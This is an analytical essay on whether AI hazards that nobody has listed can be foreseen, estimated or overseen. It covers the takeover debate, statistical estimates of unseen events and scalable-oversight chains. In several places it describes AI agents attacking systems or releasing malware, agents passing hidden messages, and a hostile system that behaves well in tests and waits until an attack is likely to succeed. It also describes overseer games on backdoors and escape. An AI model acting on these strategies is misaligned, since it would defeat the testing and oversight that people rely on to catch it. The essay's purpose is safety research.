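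Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that intelligence is not power. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" divides intelligence into capability and power, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages in getting from capability to power: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a cleverer model doesn't necessarily shorten the later ones.

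Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They say these limits "are (and should be)" external, so the claim is partly a recommendation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that impacts may arrive gradually only at first.

The four stages describe well how a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool, but they don't fit a break-in. Nobody at Hugging Face chose to adopt OpenAI's agents, and no regulator had to approve them. The external limits that matter for an attacker are locks, monitoring and other people's willingness to help, and these work only if somebody maintains them.

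Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt the victory claim, particularly a victory within months, but little reason to doubt the existence claim.

### What would count as evidence?

Critics can find a flaw in every takeover plan that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and the two can always answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. Examining particular plans can't refute this answer, because it refers to plans that nobody has thought of. But if it were sufficient by itself, the same reasoning would show that no vault is secure, since any vault might have an undiscovered weakness. It would also support the opposite conclusion about AI, since people might have an undiscovered defence against it.

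In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review, Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand, and concluded that the systems' values would turn out alien. Developers now train systems by methods they don't fully understand, and the book uses this as a reason for the same conclusion. Collier thinks the change might support the opposite conclusion, because current systems learn from human writing and their misbehaviour has usually had understandable causes. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back.

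Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. This is a reason to trust his confidence less, but Shariatmadari points out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

However, a claim about unknown strategies can be testable. People can forecast that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves, and anyone can check the forecast by playing against it. The existence claim could be tested in a similar way. Before a security exercise, defenders could write down every route they expect an AI attacker to take. Independent judges would then count how many successful attacks took a different route.

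Suppose one side predicts that half of successful attacks will be unlisted, and the other predicts a tenth. If exactly one of ten independent attacks is unlisted, that result has a probability of about 1 percent under the first prediction and 39 percent under the second, so it favours the second by about 40 to 1. Repeating the exercise with stronger attackers would show whether the unlisted share grows with the gap in ability, as Yudkowsky and Soares should expect. The software flaws that AI systems found in 2026 mostly belonged to familiar classes, which is some evidence against their view, but only for systems about as good as human experts.

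The victory claim is much harder to test. Testing it directly would require building a superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the test. Researchers could gather indirect evidence by measuring how large an advantage people need to beat systems that are increasingly smarter than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor offer another test by predicting that AI systems will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Large, repeated AI victories in these areas would undermine their view that few tasks resemble chess.

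Their wider view is also hard to refute. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because it is about how slowly AI affects society, not how fast the technology improves. That is consistent, but it means that decisive evidence would arrive late for them too.

The dispute about evidence is old. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company that claimed its tools would soon let it take over the world, and asked what could convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal or human brains. This standard is suitably high, but it gives the investor no way to recognise such an invention beforehand.

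### Would weaker systems reveal each hazard first?

Paul Christiano, who criticised Yudkowsky's picture of an AI system patched with penalties, has long expected AI capability to grow fairly continuously. Before anyone builds a system that can carry out a catastrophic plan, someone will probably have built one slightly worse at it. If the weaker system tries the plan and fails, people can add the hazard to their list before a stronger system succeeds.

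Collier thinks people could learn from earlier AI systems even if progress were fast, provided it was continuous. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI systems to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in that range. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump. Collier doesn't see how he could be so certain, without assuming one, that people will fail to learn from earlier systems.

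One defense of him is that continuous improvement in skills can produce an abrupt change in results. Consider a plan with 20 steps that must all succeed, and assume for simplicity that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A system that improves from 80 to 99 percent reliability at each step of a long plan goes from almost certain failure to probable success. Evaluators could foresee this by measuring the individual steps, but they would know which steps to measure only if the plan were already on their list.

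A system might also wait. If it would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from success, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 50 percent. The first attempt anyone saw would then be more likely than not to work. Earlier systems would have behaved well because an attempt was not yet worthwhile, so people would have learned very little from their good behaviour.

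The argument requires every earlier system to be both patient and good at judging its own chances. The agents of 2026 were neither. OpenAI's agents attacked a company because they misunderstood how the scorer worked, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 released malicious software because it thought it was in a simulation. Systems this clumsy are likely to reveal many hazards early. But an agent that waited successfully would cause no incident, so the recorded incidents can't show that all agents are clumsy.

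Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed because its designers had not perfectly anticipated conditions that tests on Earth could only approximate. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between safe and dangerous systems. Without one, each generation of systems would be a fairly good guide to the next.

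A new kind of AI could create the break. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers will eventually discover a fairly simple core of intelligence that takes surprisingly little computing power to train. People might then learn little from language models about the new AI's hazards, however gradually those models had improved. The human brain shows that something like this is possible, but not that researchers will find it suddenly.

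Progress that is gradual for developers can also seem sudden to everyone else. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that steady progress inside a company looked instantaneous to the public on the day AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If a company kept its failures secret, everyone else would miss the warnings that Christiano's view relies on.

### Harm without victory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that treating AI as a normal technology does not make its effects predictable. They note that harms from AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery feeds a user's delusions, surprised most observers. They wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. People had foreseen harm to mental health in general, by analogy with social media, but not the form it would take.

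Leading critics of the victory claim also cite AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years to 2026. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. The critics therefore expect plenty of harm that no one has listed in advance, even if much of it comes from how people use AI rather than from a system's strategy.

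Of the four objections, only gradual progress gives people a way to complete their lists of hazards, and only if they notice early failures and have time to respond. Chaos and missing data rule out some exotic hazards. The objection that nobody can refute an appeal to unknown strategies weakens the case for certain doom, but it can't show that a list is complete. The difference between intelligence and power doesn't help much either, because a system can do enormous damage without defeating humanity. California's statute counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an AI system that tried to defeat humanity and failed could easily cause that many.

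## Can a probability be put on hazards nobody has listed?

Both sides in the dispute about AI takeover expect some harm that nobody has listed. The probability of such harm matters to anyone deciding whether to release a system, because a one in a million chance of an unlisted catastrophe calls for a different response from a one in ten chance. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often something new will turn up, even when they can't say what it will be.

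### Counting the kinds that appeared once

Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of cases. The estimate came out of work by Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good on breaking the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park. Alexander Corbet had a related question in the early 1940s. He had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two.

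Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 500 times and sorts the runs by the method the agent used. Ten methods appear exactly once, so the chance that the next run will use a new method is about 10/500, or 2 percent. If the evaluator set aside one of the 500 runs at random, there would be a 10 in 500 chance that its method was missing from the other 499, because this happens only with the ten methods that appeared once. The next run is in much the same position as the one set aside.

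The estimate depends on how the evaluator sorts the runs. If she compares the exact sequence of commands, all 500 runs may be different, and the estimated chance that the next will be new is 100 percent. If she sorts them by the kind of harm they could cause, every kind may have appeared several times, and the estimate is zero, meaning that new kinds are too rare to measure with these runs. The 2 percent estimate is for new methods, which may be harmless, so it is not the chance of an accident.

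### What a clean record can rule out

Something new can still happen even if its estimated probability is zero. For an event that has never happened in *n* tests, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the event has probability *p* in each test and the tests are independent, the chance that it happens in none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher.

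After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the event's probability is 0.1 percent. If people then use the system 10 million times, the event could happen 10,000 times, or it might never happen, because 0.1 percent is only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one expected event in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean runs.

A check of a few thousand runs can easily miss a real danger. Anthropic's security tests had six break-ins in 141,006 runs, and someone who checked 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88 percent chance of finding none of them.

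The rule also assumes that testers notice the event when it happens. Anthropic overlooked those break-ins until it went back and searched for them. This is a particular problem for unlisted hazards, because a tester who has never thought of a danger may record a run as clean even when the danger occurred.

### Software flaws as undiscovered species

Software testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to find flaws. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats this as a search for new species. Each input is like a trapped animal, and the input's species might be the path it takes through the program's code. He expects the rare species already found to be a guide to those not yet found.

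To test his estimates, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer made new inputs from earlier ones that had produced interesting behavior, so the inputs were not a random sample. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs, although Böhme calls the evaluation preliminary.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the Good-Turing method to programs in which the fuzzer has found no errors. An input that exposed an error would be the first of its kind, so the chance of an error can't be greater than the chance of finding anything new. The method therefore gives an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, without the tester having to describe the error beforehand. But something still has to detect the error, such as a tool that reports when the program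 reads the wrong part of memory.

The chance of finding a flaw comes close to a probability for an unlisted hazard, but it applies to one input at a time. Böhme imagines a client who wants that chance to be at most one in 100 million. According to his paper, Google was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day across more than 50 projects. At the client's limit, that many inputs would find flaws about 100,000 times a day.

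The estimate also applies only to inputs the fuzzer would generate, but an attacker can choose inputs the fuzzer would almost never try. Heavy fuzzing had missed the old flaw in FFmpeg, for example.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses in a test may still get a dangerous answer later. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this variation to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each question, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer would show a given unwanted behaviour. A question with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe if an evaluator asks it only once.

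Jones and colleagues then examined how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the tenth highest probability is roughly what to expect from the most dangerous question in 100, and the highest is what to expect from the most dangerous in 1,000. They transformed the probabilities with logarithms, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

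In an invented example, the exponent falls from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, halving each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the most dangerous one | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 percent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10 percent | Forecast |

The most dangerous question in the test would get a bad answer only once in 10,000 attempts, but the trend suggests that some untested question is much more dangerous.

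Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. Some misses were large enough that the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

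The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when forecasts matter most. Multiple-choice answers are also a weak guide to what a model would do as an agent.

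This is a real advance for a developer who already has a list of dangerous behaviours, because it gives warning that questions nobody has asked may produce one of them. But Jones and colleagues had to specify each behaviour before they could measure its probability, so the method cannot forecast a harm that is missing from the list.

### When past runs are a poor guide

All these estimates assume that future cases will come from the same source as the tests. Corbet could expect the same forest to contain much the same butterflies the following year, but an AI developer may replace the tested model with a new one every few months. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computers became more common even within one model's training, so an early sample would have understated the later rate.

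People may also use a system differently from its testers. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of questions but not in their type. They suggest collecting realistic questions from past use or a small trial release, but admit that people will find new uses for models and that attackers will adapt their questions to the model they face.

The estimates fail completely against an agent that chooses when to attack. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is secretly hostile and will attack only when it is likely to succeed. If no test offers such an opportunity, a hostile system will produce 3,000 clean runs, just as a harmless one would, so the evaluator's estimate should stay at 10 percent. If a hostile system would instead misbehave in one run in 100, the chance of it producing 3,000 clean runs would be less than one in a trillion, and the evaluator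 could practically rule out that the system is hostile.

More runs of the same kind would not help with the patient system. The evaluator would need tests in which the system believed an attack would work, or evidence other than its behaviour.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Without a suitable sample, people can still have degrees of belief. In Bayesian theory, a rational person divides a total probability of 1 among the possibilities they consider, and revises the shares as evidence comes in. If the listed possibilities already add up to 1, nothing is left for an unlisted one. The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, an entry for "something else". An engineer investigating a broken machine might give 50 percent to a software fault, 30 percent to human error and 20 percent to something else.

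Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all entry for unlisted possibilities makes sense. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) study what they call limited awareness, the failure to consider possibilities that matter to a decision. They object to a catch-all that covers *every* other way the world might be, because nobody can grasp the full set of possibilities from which to subtract the listed ones. De Canson defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that this kind of objection fails and that orthodox Bayesian theory needs no amendment. On this view, someone who notices a new possibility has learned to divide up one that was already included.

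Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all, which covers whatever a person suspects they have left out. They compare it to everyday vague thinking, as when a commuter might drive instead of cycling in case "some unusual road incident occurs", without considering whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. A safety planner needs only this modest version, but neither version gives the engineer a reason to assign "something else" 20 percent rather than 2 percent.

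### What happens when somebody notices a new possibility

People can become aware of a new possibility in two ways. In refinement, they divide a possibility they had already considered into more detailed ones, as when a householder who expects burglars realizes that they could come down the chimney. In expansion, they notice a possibility that is incompatible with all the ones they had considered. If they have a list of hazards, a new way of causing a listed harm is a refinement. A new kind of harm is an expansion, unless the list has a catch-all entry such as "any other harm", in which case it is a refinement of that entry.

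*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), proposes a rule for revising beliefs in such cases. The old possibilities may lose probability to the new one, but they should keep the same proportions to each other. Suppose the engineer has considered only a software fault, at two-thirds, and human error, at one-third. A colleague points out that mice may have chewed a cable, and the engineer gives this a probability of one half. The software fault then falls to one-third and human error to one-sixth, so the first is still twice as likely as the second.

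Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people don't always have to follow this rule. In an example from their book, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This explains the lie innocently, so an affair should become less likely relative to friendship, but the rule would keep the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged.

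Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version, in which a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any such general rule exists, because a new idea can change how all the old ones relate to each other.

Their objection matters for hazard lists. Suppose a developer estimated the risk of various attacks on the assumption that its agents worked alone, then learned that they were leaving each other messages. The developer should add joint attacks to the list and also revise its existing estimates, because agents that share what they learn may be better at many of the attacks already listed. Just scaling down the existing estimates to make room for the new entry would be a mistake.

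### Expecting a surprise without describing it

People often have good reason to expect a surprise they can't describe. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of people who go to an arts festival partly to discover genres they have never heard of. Likewise, someone who has repeatedly overlooked important possibilities in new or complicated situations should expect to do so again.

The record of AI incidents is too short for a precise estimate. None of the five cases in which AI agents surprised their testers involved a new kind of harm. If the cases were independent draws from a stable source, the probability that the next case will involve one could still be as high as 45 percent, according to the full formula behind the rule of three. (The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few cases.) The cases are neither independent nor from a stable source, so even this loose limit is doubtful.

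Steele and Stefánsson do find one constraint on such expectations. If people expect only to become more aware, without any loss of judgement, their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose a planner gives unlisted hazards 5 percent but expects to give them 10 percent, on average, once she knows more about what they are. She should move to 10 percent now. Otherwise, someone could offer her a series of bets that she would accept one by one but that together would guarantee her a loss.

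A planner may expect her probability for unlisted hazards to change a great deal. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 1 percent or 19 percent, her present figure should be the average, 10 percent, even though she is sure she will abandon it. This rule keeps her beliefs consistent but doesn't make them accurate. Another planner with the same evidence could start at 1 percent and be just as consistent.

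Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect discoveries they can't yet imagine, and use their choices to infer the probability and value those people assign to such discoveries. This method can measure how much a decision-maker fears the unknown, but not whether the fear is justified.

Expecting surprises can justify rejecting an option that looks good when judged by its listed outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 90 percent and an average value of +10, compared with zero for doing nothing. If the unlisted outcomes, which have the remaining 10 percent, average −100, the plan is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and a policymaker should reject it. If they average −80, the plan is worth +1 and the policymaker should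 go ahead. The decision therefore depends on the average value assigned to the unlisted outcomes. That number is very hard to defend, and people disagree about who should have to defend it.

Doing nothing can bring surprises too, because the climate might change in ways nobody has predicted. The policymaker therefore has to compare the unlisted outcomes of both choices. The same is true of releasing an AI system. Withholding the system might prevent unknown good effects, so the possibility of unknown bad ones is not enough reason to oppose its release. An opponent also needs a reason to expect worse surprises from releasing the system than from withholding it, such as the difficulty of withdrawing it afterwards.

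Expecting an unlisted hazard, without knowing what it will be, doesn't help anyone choose a particular test, but it can justify paying for general protection. Suppose an unlisted accident would cost $100 million, and a recovery system would halve the damage. The system would be worth $500,000 to someone who thinks such an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, and $10 million to someone who puts the chance at 20 percent. Both should buy it for $300,000 and refuse it at $12 million. If it costs $5 million, the decision depends on whose estimate is closer to right, and the evidence may not settle that.

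## Can AI systems foresee the strategies of more capable ones?

Estimating the probability of unlisted hazards doesn't identify them, but someone cleverer might be able to. The argument that nobody can predict a smarter agent's every act applies to people working unaided, and a developer who can't anticipate what a new AI system will do could ask an older one for help. The older system would be slightly less capable than the new one, but perhaps much better than the developer at working out how the new one might cause harm.

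### A chain of small steps

Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this idea in *Approval-directed behavior works best when the overseer is very smart* (2014). He argued that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, and that the slightly smarter agent can then oversee one that is smarter still, and so on. In his example, a human rates the actions an AI system proposes, and may consult the system about the ratings. As the system improves, the human gets better advice, so together they can oversee a more capable version of it.

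*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a modern version of this idea. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is trustworthy. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and the chain could in theory reach systems far beyond human understanding. Each agent only has to help assess a successor slightly more capable than itself.

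But every step has to work. If each of ten steps succeeds with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For the whole chain to be 95 percent reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable. (If failures tended to occur together, the chain would do better than 60 percent, because a chain that survived the first step would probably survive the rest.)

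Smaller steps are easier, but a chain needs more of them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for the best compromise by treating each step as a game between an overseer and an attacker, with Elo ratings like those of chess players. Suppose the system at the end of the chain is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that an overseer beats an equally capable attacker 99 percent of the time. Their formula then gives these results:

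| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | 99% | 76% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |

The best plan here has seven steps. Adding more makes each step smaller but barely raises its chance of success, because even an equally capable attacker wins 1 percent of the time. If the game favoured neither side, the best plan would be a single step, which would work about once in 1,000 attempts.

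The number of steps also grows as long as developers keep building more capable systems. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the "control half life", the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each generation carried a 5 percent risk of losing control and a new generation arrived every six months, the half life would be a little under seven years.

### Finding, recognising and explaining

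An AI system could help people foresee a more capable system's strategies by finding a dangerous strategy itself, recognising one when somebody shows it the plan, or explaining the danger to people. It could be good at one of these and bad at the others. For example, grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games often recognised clever moves they had failed to find, and a chess engine can find a winning move without helping a beginner understand why it wins.

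Strong cognitive uncontainability threatens all three abilities. A helper that lacks the facts behind a strategy won't think of it, and won't see the danger if shown the plan. If the helper has the facts, people may still not be able to follow its explanation. The Arbital entry *strong uncontainability* asks whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to us even after we saw them work, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

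The medieval householder is in a better position than the chimpanzee because someone could teach him how pressure affects temperature. A chain of intermediaries could help in cases like his. A physicist in 1850 already knew that compressing a gas heats it, so he could have recognised most of an air conditioner and explained it to people who had never heard of the idea.

If people are in the chimpanzee's position, they can still act on an AI helper's warning without understanding it. But they would have to judge the helper by its record, and a helper that was right about familiar dangers might be wrong about an unfamiliar one.

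### What happens when the overseer falls behind

Engels and colleagues tested language models as overseers in four games. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rose with general ability, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an attacker rated 400 points above the overseer. With that lead, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game.

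| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of fewer than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

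These success rates are extrapolated from simple games and don't measure how often real oversight would succeed. Researchers told the attacking models to deceive, and a third model decided what happened in the war game. Success also depended heavily on the game. In debates, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Stronger models produced more successful backdoors mainly because their code was more likely to work, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

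The overseers also knew roughly what to look for. A villager in Mafia knows that one player is an enemy, and a code reviewer knows that there may be a backdoor. The games therefore mostly tested whether models could recognise a known kind of threat. They would have been harder if the overseers had needed to work out what the threat was.

### More time for the weaker player

Christiano's proposal requires a weaker agent to make up for its disadvantage by thinking longer. Chess programs provide some evidence that this works, though it takes more computation.

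In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a hobbyist played the 2013 version of Stockfish against the 2021 version. The old program needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that AlphaZero still dominated an older Stockfish that had ten times as much time. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only with 30 times as much time.

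*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) compared neural networks of different sizes. A network 13 times smaller than its teacher played equally well when it ran 850 searches per move and the teacher ran 64. In another test, a small network was 176 rating points behind when both sides ran 25 searches, and 258 behind when both ran 250. Extra searches therefore close the gap only if the stronger player doesn't get them too.

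Extra time also helped less and less. Braun's main network gained about 470 rating points when its searches per move rose from 100 to 1,000, but fewer than 140 when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000. A much weaker helper might need an impractical amount of time to catch up.

These experiments measured how well the engines played, not whether one could predict the other's moves. Two equally strong players often choose different moves, so an old engine with more time might match a new engine's results without foreseeing its plans. Both engines also have all the rules of chess, and more time lets the weaker one examine more of the same game. A medieval householder, by contrast, would not have learned about compressors by thinking for thirty-two times as long.

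### Can one model predict another?

Researchers have begun to test prediction more directly, and capable models are in some ways quite easy to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its answers and used them to predict the rest, such as predicting its decisions from its probability estimates. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in highly capable models' answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict, apparently because they were less consistent.

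The predictor can also be much weaker than the model it predicts, because it can learn the model's habits without being able to do the model's tasks. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), researchers trained a specialised forecaster on a reasoning model's past behaviour. Given one example of the model's reasoning, the forecaster predicted the model's behaviour more accurately than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text, while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

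Past behaviour is a poorer guide to what an agent will do in a new setting. Imagine a delivery robot that has always taken the shorter of two roads, which was also the emptier one. It moves to a town where the shorter road is more crowded. Its past behaviour doesn't show whether it was minimising distance or traffic, so an observer can't tell which road it will take. But if a third road is both longer and more crowded than the others, the observer can rule it out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Ruling out every harmful decision would be enough for safety, but the observer first has to know which decisions are available.

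Asking a model about itself doesn't seem to help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave in general but little knowledge of themselves. An older model's answers might therefore be about as useful as a new model's for predicting what the new model will do, and easier to trust.

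All of these studies examined which known answer or action a model would choose. A more direct test of foresight would be to have a weaker model list every strategy it expects a stronger one to use, and then compare the list with what the stronger model does. Little evidence of this kind seems to exist so far.

AI systems have become good at forecasting world events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that an AI system came third in a forecasting tournament of about 50 questions, behind two humans. The post also compares forecasts of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One AI system gave a probability of 7 percent after five minutes and $8 worth of computation, a second gave 8.8 percent, and a top human forecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

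At $8 a question, a safety planner could get estimates for 1,000 possible hazards for $8,000. But each question has to name the event, and according to the post, there is less evidence about how these systems handle long-term or very strange events. The systems gave a treaty to slow AI development a 1 or 2 percent probability. The post's author, who is part of a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' expertise.

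### Weak teachers and automated researchers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, mistakes included, as a stand-in for people training a superhuman system. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and adjusted the training to encourage GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

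The strong model could outperform its teacher because it already knew a lot about the tasks. Similarly, someone fluent in French who sees a badly translated word list can work out that the task is translation and do it properly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later traced the main limits on such gains to the quality of the weak model and the way the strong one is trained. Too much training teaches the strong model to copy the errors in the weak model's labels.

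In this method, the teacher doesn't foresee the student's strategies. People just hope the student will behave well in cases the teacher can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether it does without another way to judge those cases.

By 2026, AI systems were doing some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results.

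The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the humans had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

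Chen and colleagues also tested one step of the chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 develop training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. After about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the capability gap was very small, and Sonnet 5 started with the ten problems to fix already identified.

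The alignment test used Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts a model through simulated scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. This sort of tool runs the model and observes what it does, so it doesn't need to predict the model's actions and may reveal some that nobody expected. However, it can't reveal a strategy that the model never uses during the audit, and somebody still has to judge which of the observed actions are bad.

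### Several helpers with the same blind spot

A developer might ask several AI systems to look for hazards, so that one catches what another misses. If three systems each miss a hazard 10 percent of the time, independently, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss the hazard about 5 percent of the time, and adding more systems with the same blind spot won't bring that rate below 5 percent.

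*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It compared models from different developers, so one company reusing its own work can't be the only explanation. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from looking for hazards, but developers who train on much of the same text could easily produce systems that overlook the same ones.

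Similarity also has an advantage, and is probably part of the reason models in *Strangers to Themselves* were useful guides to one another. A helper that thinks like the new system is more likely to come up with the same strategy, but also more likely to share that system's mistakes about what is harmless.

### Helpers that people cannot fully trust

People must trust the first system in the chain without a trusted AI system to vouch for it. If its hidden goal is for its successors to carry out a harmful plan, it can leave that plan off the list. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an honest system could mislead people. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. People may also not think to check for some mistakes. For example, an agent might name a secret test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which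 would reveal the test to the model it was testing.

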